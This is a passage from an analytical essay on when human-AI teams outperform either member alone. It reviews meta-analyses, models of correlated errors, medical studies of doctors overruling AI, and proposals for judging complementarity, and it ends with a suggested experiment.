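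The simulation in which the human and machine had different objectives, with the human's error weights taken from prospect theory, has the same limitation. The researchers judged the pair by a mixture of the two objectives, and the pair beat both the human and the machine, usually by relying on only one of them in each case. But the weights used to combine the predictions were chosen with hindsight, so the pair couldn't do worse than the better prediction in any single case, which made this result almost inevitable.

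Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, builds hindsight into the standard of comparison instead. A team counts as complementary only if it beats an imaginary adviser who picks the better of the two predictions in every case. A team that only chooses between the predictions can't do this, and for yes-or-no outcomes, neither can a team that averages probabilities. For example, if the two parties put the risk of a defendant missing court at 0.6 and 0.8, and the defendant does miss court, no number between them is more accurate than 0.8.

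Ferrario suggests that this standard may suit high-stakes decisions. But an agency can't hire the imaginary adviser, so the usual comparison with each party's overall record is more useful. By that comparison, averaging probabilities can help. Suppose two defendants both miss court. The judge had put their risks at 0.9 and 0.3, and the model had put them at 0.3 and 0.9. Under the bail model's logarithmic penalty, the judge and the model each have an average penalty of 0.65. Averaging their predictions gives 0.6 for both defendants and lowers the penalty to 0.51.

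### What happens in experiments

Real teams of people and AI usually do worse than the better of the two working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring could be compared. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23.

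Human-machine teams did worse than their better member alone, by 0.27, when people had to choose between fixed options, but better, by 0.19, when people created something, such as a text or an image. The 34 results for creative tasks were too few to rule out an average gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Which party was better at the task mattered more. Teams beat both parties by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People classified 81 percent of bird photographs correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI. They identified only 55 percent of fake hotel reviews alone and 69 percent with the AI. They would have done better on the reviews by accepting all of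 the AI's answers. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems analysed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with generative AI. They used AI agents to search for papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, so the evidence lags behind the newest models.

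The four-part scheme has no obvious place for either of the 2024 analysis's main findings. It defines "task" as the objective and the thing an agent tries to predict, but choosing and creating differ mainly in the available actions, which the scheme counts as part of the output. The scheme also describes how people and machines differ in kind but doesn't cover which is better at a particular job.

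Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the advantage of creative work to how people divide it. Someone can supply the idea for a picture and leave the details to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made a complete decision and the person then chose between the two. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned each party separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, based on just four results. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better than those that did not, although other features of the experiments could explain the difference.

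Experience may also matter. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations but not the outcomes, teams scored 0.31 below the better of the person or the AI alone. When people saw both explanations and outcomes, teams scored 0.30 above that benchmark, though the plausible range for this estimate includes zero.

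None of these studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else may account for the difference. If feedback is the cause, the relevant part of the scheme is past experience, D. But Rastogi and colleagues use D to compare a lifetime of human experience with a machine's training data, whereas people in these experiments lacked experience of the machine's mistakes.

### Making different mistakes

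The scheme's best route to a prediction is through the mistakes the two parties share. Suppose their errors both average zero, have the same variance σ² and have a correlation of ρ. The squared error of an equal average is then

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

In the example with ten features, when the parties share no features, their errors correlate at 1/6 because neither can predict the noise. Averaging cuts the error from 6 to 3.5, or by 42 percent. When they share eight features, the correlation is 1/2, and averaging cuts the error from 2 to 1.5, or by 25 percent. So a difference in input, Xₕ ≠ Xₘ, lets us predict something about the team. A difference in processing can too, if the parties make different mistakes with the same facts as a result.

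The prediction changes if one party is much better than the other. A fixed weighted average can beat the better party only if ρ is lower than the better party's typical error divided by the worse party's. If a screener's typical error is twice the model's, ρ must be below 0.5. The same amount of shared information can therefore allow a gain when the parties are equally good but prevent one when one party is much better. This may be one reason the experimental teams did so badly when the AI was better.

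In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a person who doesn't know how accurate the AI is. They ask only whether the person can be sure of improving on their own judgment. If the AI's answers are at least somewhat related to the truth and its errors are negatively correlated with the person's, some rule for combining the two guarantees an improvement. If the errors are positively correlated, the person can be sure of a gain only if the AI is accurate enough, and their own judgment poor enough, to make up for the shared mistakes. If the person knew how accurate the AI was, almost any new information would help.

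Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. The errors correlated at 0.22 for the results of social-science experiments and at 0.96 for questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting test. The 0.96 correlation may reflect something unusual about the data, because both sets of forecasts were poor. People's average squared error on those questions was 0.51 and the models' was 0.45, while answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. The researchers also tried to make the models' errors differ more from people's, for example by asking for contrarian reasoning. Only one of 12 attempts produced a negative correlation, and in that case combining the forecasts reduced the error by about 6 percent.

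In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the stronger claim that above a threshold correlation, no rule that uses only the parties' answers and confidence can beat the better party. In image-classification data, pairs below their threshold gained 4.2 percentage points and pairs above it gained almost nothing. It is plausible that less correlated pairs gain more, but the threshold is unreliable. Its simple version equals the parties' accuracy and holds only when that accuracy is close to 50 percent, yet the researchers apply it to parties who are right 80 percent of the time. They also write that more accurate parties need a lower correlation, but their formula implies the opposite.

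Confidence matters because someone has to choose when the person and the model disagree. If the model is less confident when it is wrong, the screener can use its confidence to judge when to overrule it. Rastogi and colleagues list uncertainty under the output part of the scheme. But in the 2024 analysis, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference, so providing this information is not enough.

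### Who corrects whom

The most exact conditions concern cases where the person and the AI disagree. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider yes-or-no decisions in which the team always keeps an answer that both gave. They prove that such a team outperforms both the person and the AI if and only if each is right more often than wrong in the disagreements where the final decision follows it.

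This is almost true by definition, because a team beats the AI exactly when it turns more of the AI's wrong answers into right ones than the reverse. But researchers can use it to decide what to count. Campagner and colleagues had data from seven medical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table shows two of these studies.

| | Heart traces | Bowel videos |
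|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 59% right | 77% right |
| AI alone | 70% right | 73% right |
| Doctors with AI | 66% right | 80% right |
| Doctor kept own answer against the AI's | 71 right, 102 wrong | 954 right, 251 wrong |
| Doctor switched to the AI's answer | 71 right, 12 wrong | 827 right, 540 wrong |

The teams were more accurate than both the doctors alone and the AI alone in three of the seven studies. In those three, the doctors had been slightly more accurate than the AI, and in the other four the AI had been more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. Their own counts suggest instead that doctors too often ignored good advice. In each of the four studies where the teams fell short, doctors kept a wrong answer when the AI was right more than five times as often as they gave up a correct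 answer when the AI was wrong.

The scheme doesn't distinguish between these two problems. A hospital could describe the doctors' task, information, reasoning and possible actions in full, and do the same for the AI, without learning what doctors do when the AI disagrees with them. To predict that, the hospital would need to add the AI's answer to the doctors' inputs and describe how they use it.

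### What complementarity is good for

Complementarity may also be the wrong goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that researchers can measure it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about the next patient. It is also relative to how well the doctor and the model each do alone. A bad doctor and a bad model may do better together and still do badly, and no team can improve on a model that never makes mistakes.

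One proposal is to treat past complementarity, where the team did better than either member alone, as evidence that the team is reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate answers. Other evidence includes tests on new groups of patients, whether the model predicts the right thing, and whether anyone monitors it after an update. On this view, a patient has good reason to accept the team's diagnosis if the whole process is reliable, even without complementarity.

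This proposal combines two questions that I would separate. A patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis needs to know how often the team is right, and learns little more from knowing that each member is right less often. A hospital deciding whether to pay for both a doctor and a model needs to compare the team with each member alone. Ferrario and colleagues also address the hospital's question, by weighing the gain against its cost. If adding a doctor's review to a model reduces errors from 10 to 8 per 100 patients and takes five minutes per patient, the hospital uses 250 minutes of a doctor's time for each error it avoids. It may accept that for cancer but not for a mild rash.

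They also criticise an earlier input–processing–output model of complementarity as too general to show how the parties compare and reconcile their judgments. The same objection applies to the four-part scheme. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) maps six elements, including the interaction between the parties and the social setting. This map covers more of what seems to matter, but it too classifies systems and offers no tested predictions.

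### Predicting or sorting

Nearly every person differs from nearly every machine in most of the scheme's twelve rows, yet human-machine teams on average don't achieve complementarity, so such differences aren't enough to produce it. Judges who did better than a risk algorithm when they overruled it also have the same twelve entries as the much larger number who did worse. The scheme doesn't specify how large a difference complementarity requires, or which differences cancel out.

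The scheme makes one clear quantitative prediction, that separate information should help more than shared information, and this comes from the simulations and ordinary statistics. The work on correlated errors supports the reasoning behind that prediction, but the scheme did not predict the effects of feedback, of how work is divided or of which party is better. We can file some of these effects under D or A afterwards, as in Friedman's filing system. So far the scheme has mostly sorted results, though it remains a useful checklist for designing experiments.

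An experiment could test the scheme more severely. Researchers would give screeners and a model the same facts in some cases and partly different facts in others, and record each party's predictions separately. They would use the size and correlation of the errors to calculate how much a weighted average should gain in each condition, and publish the figures before showing the screeners the model's predictions. If the screeners gained no more from the model when it had partly different facts than when it had the same facts, knowing the difference in inputs would not have been enough to predict how well they worked together.
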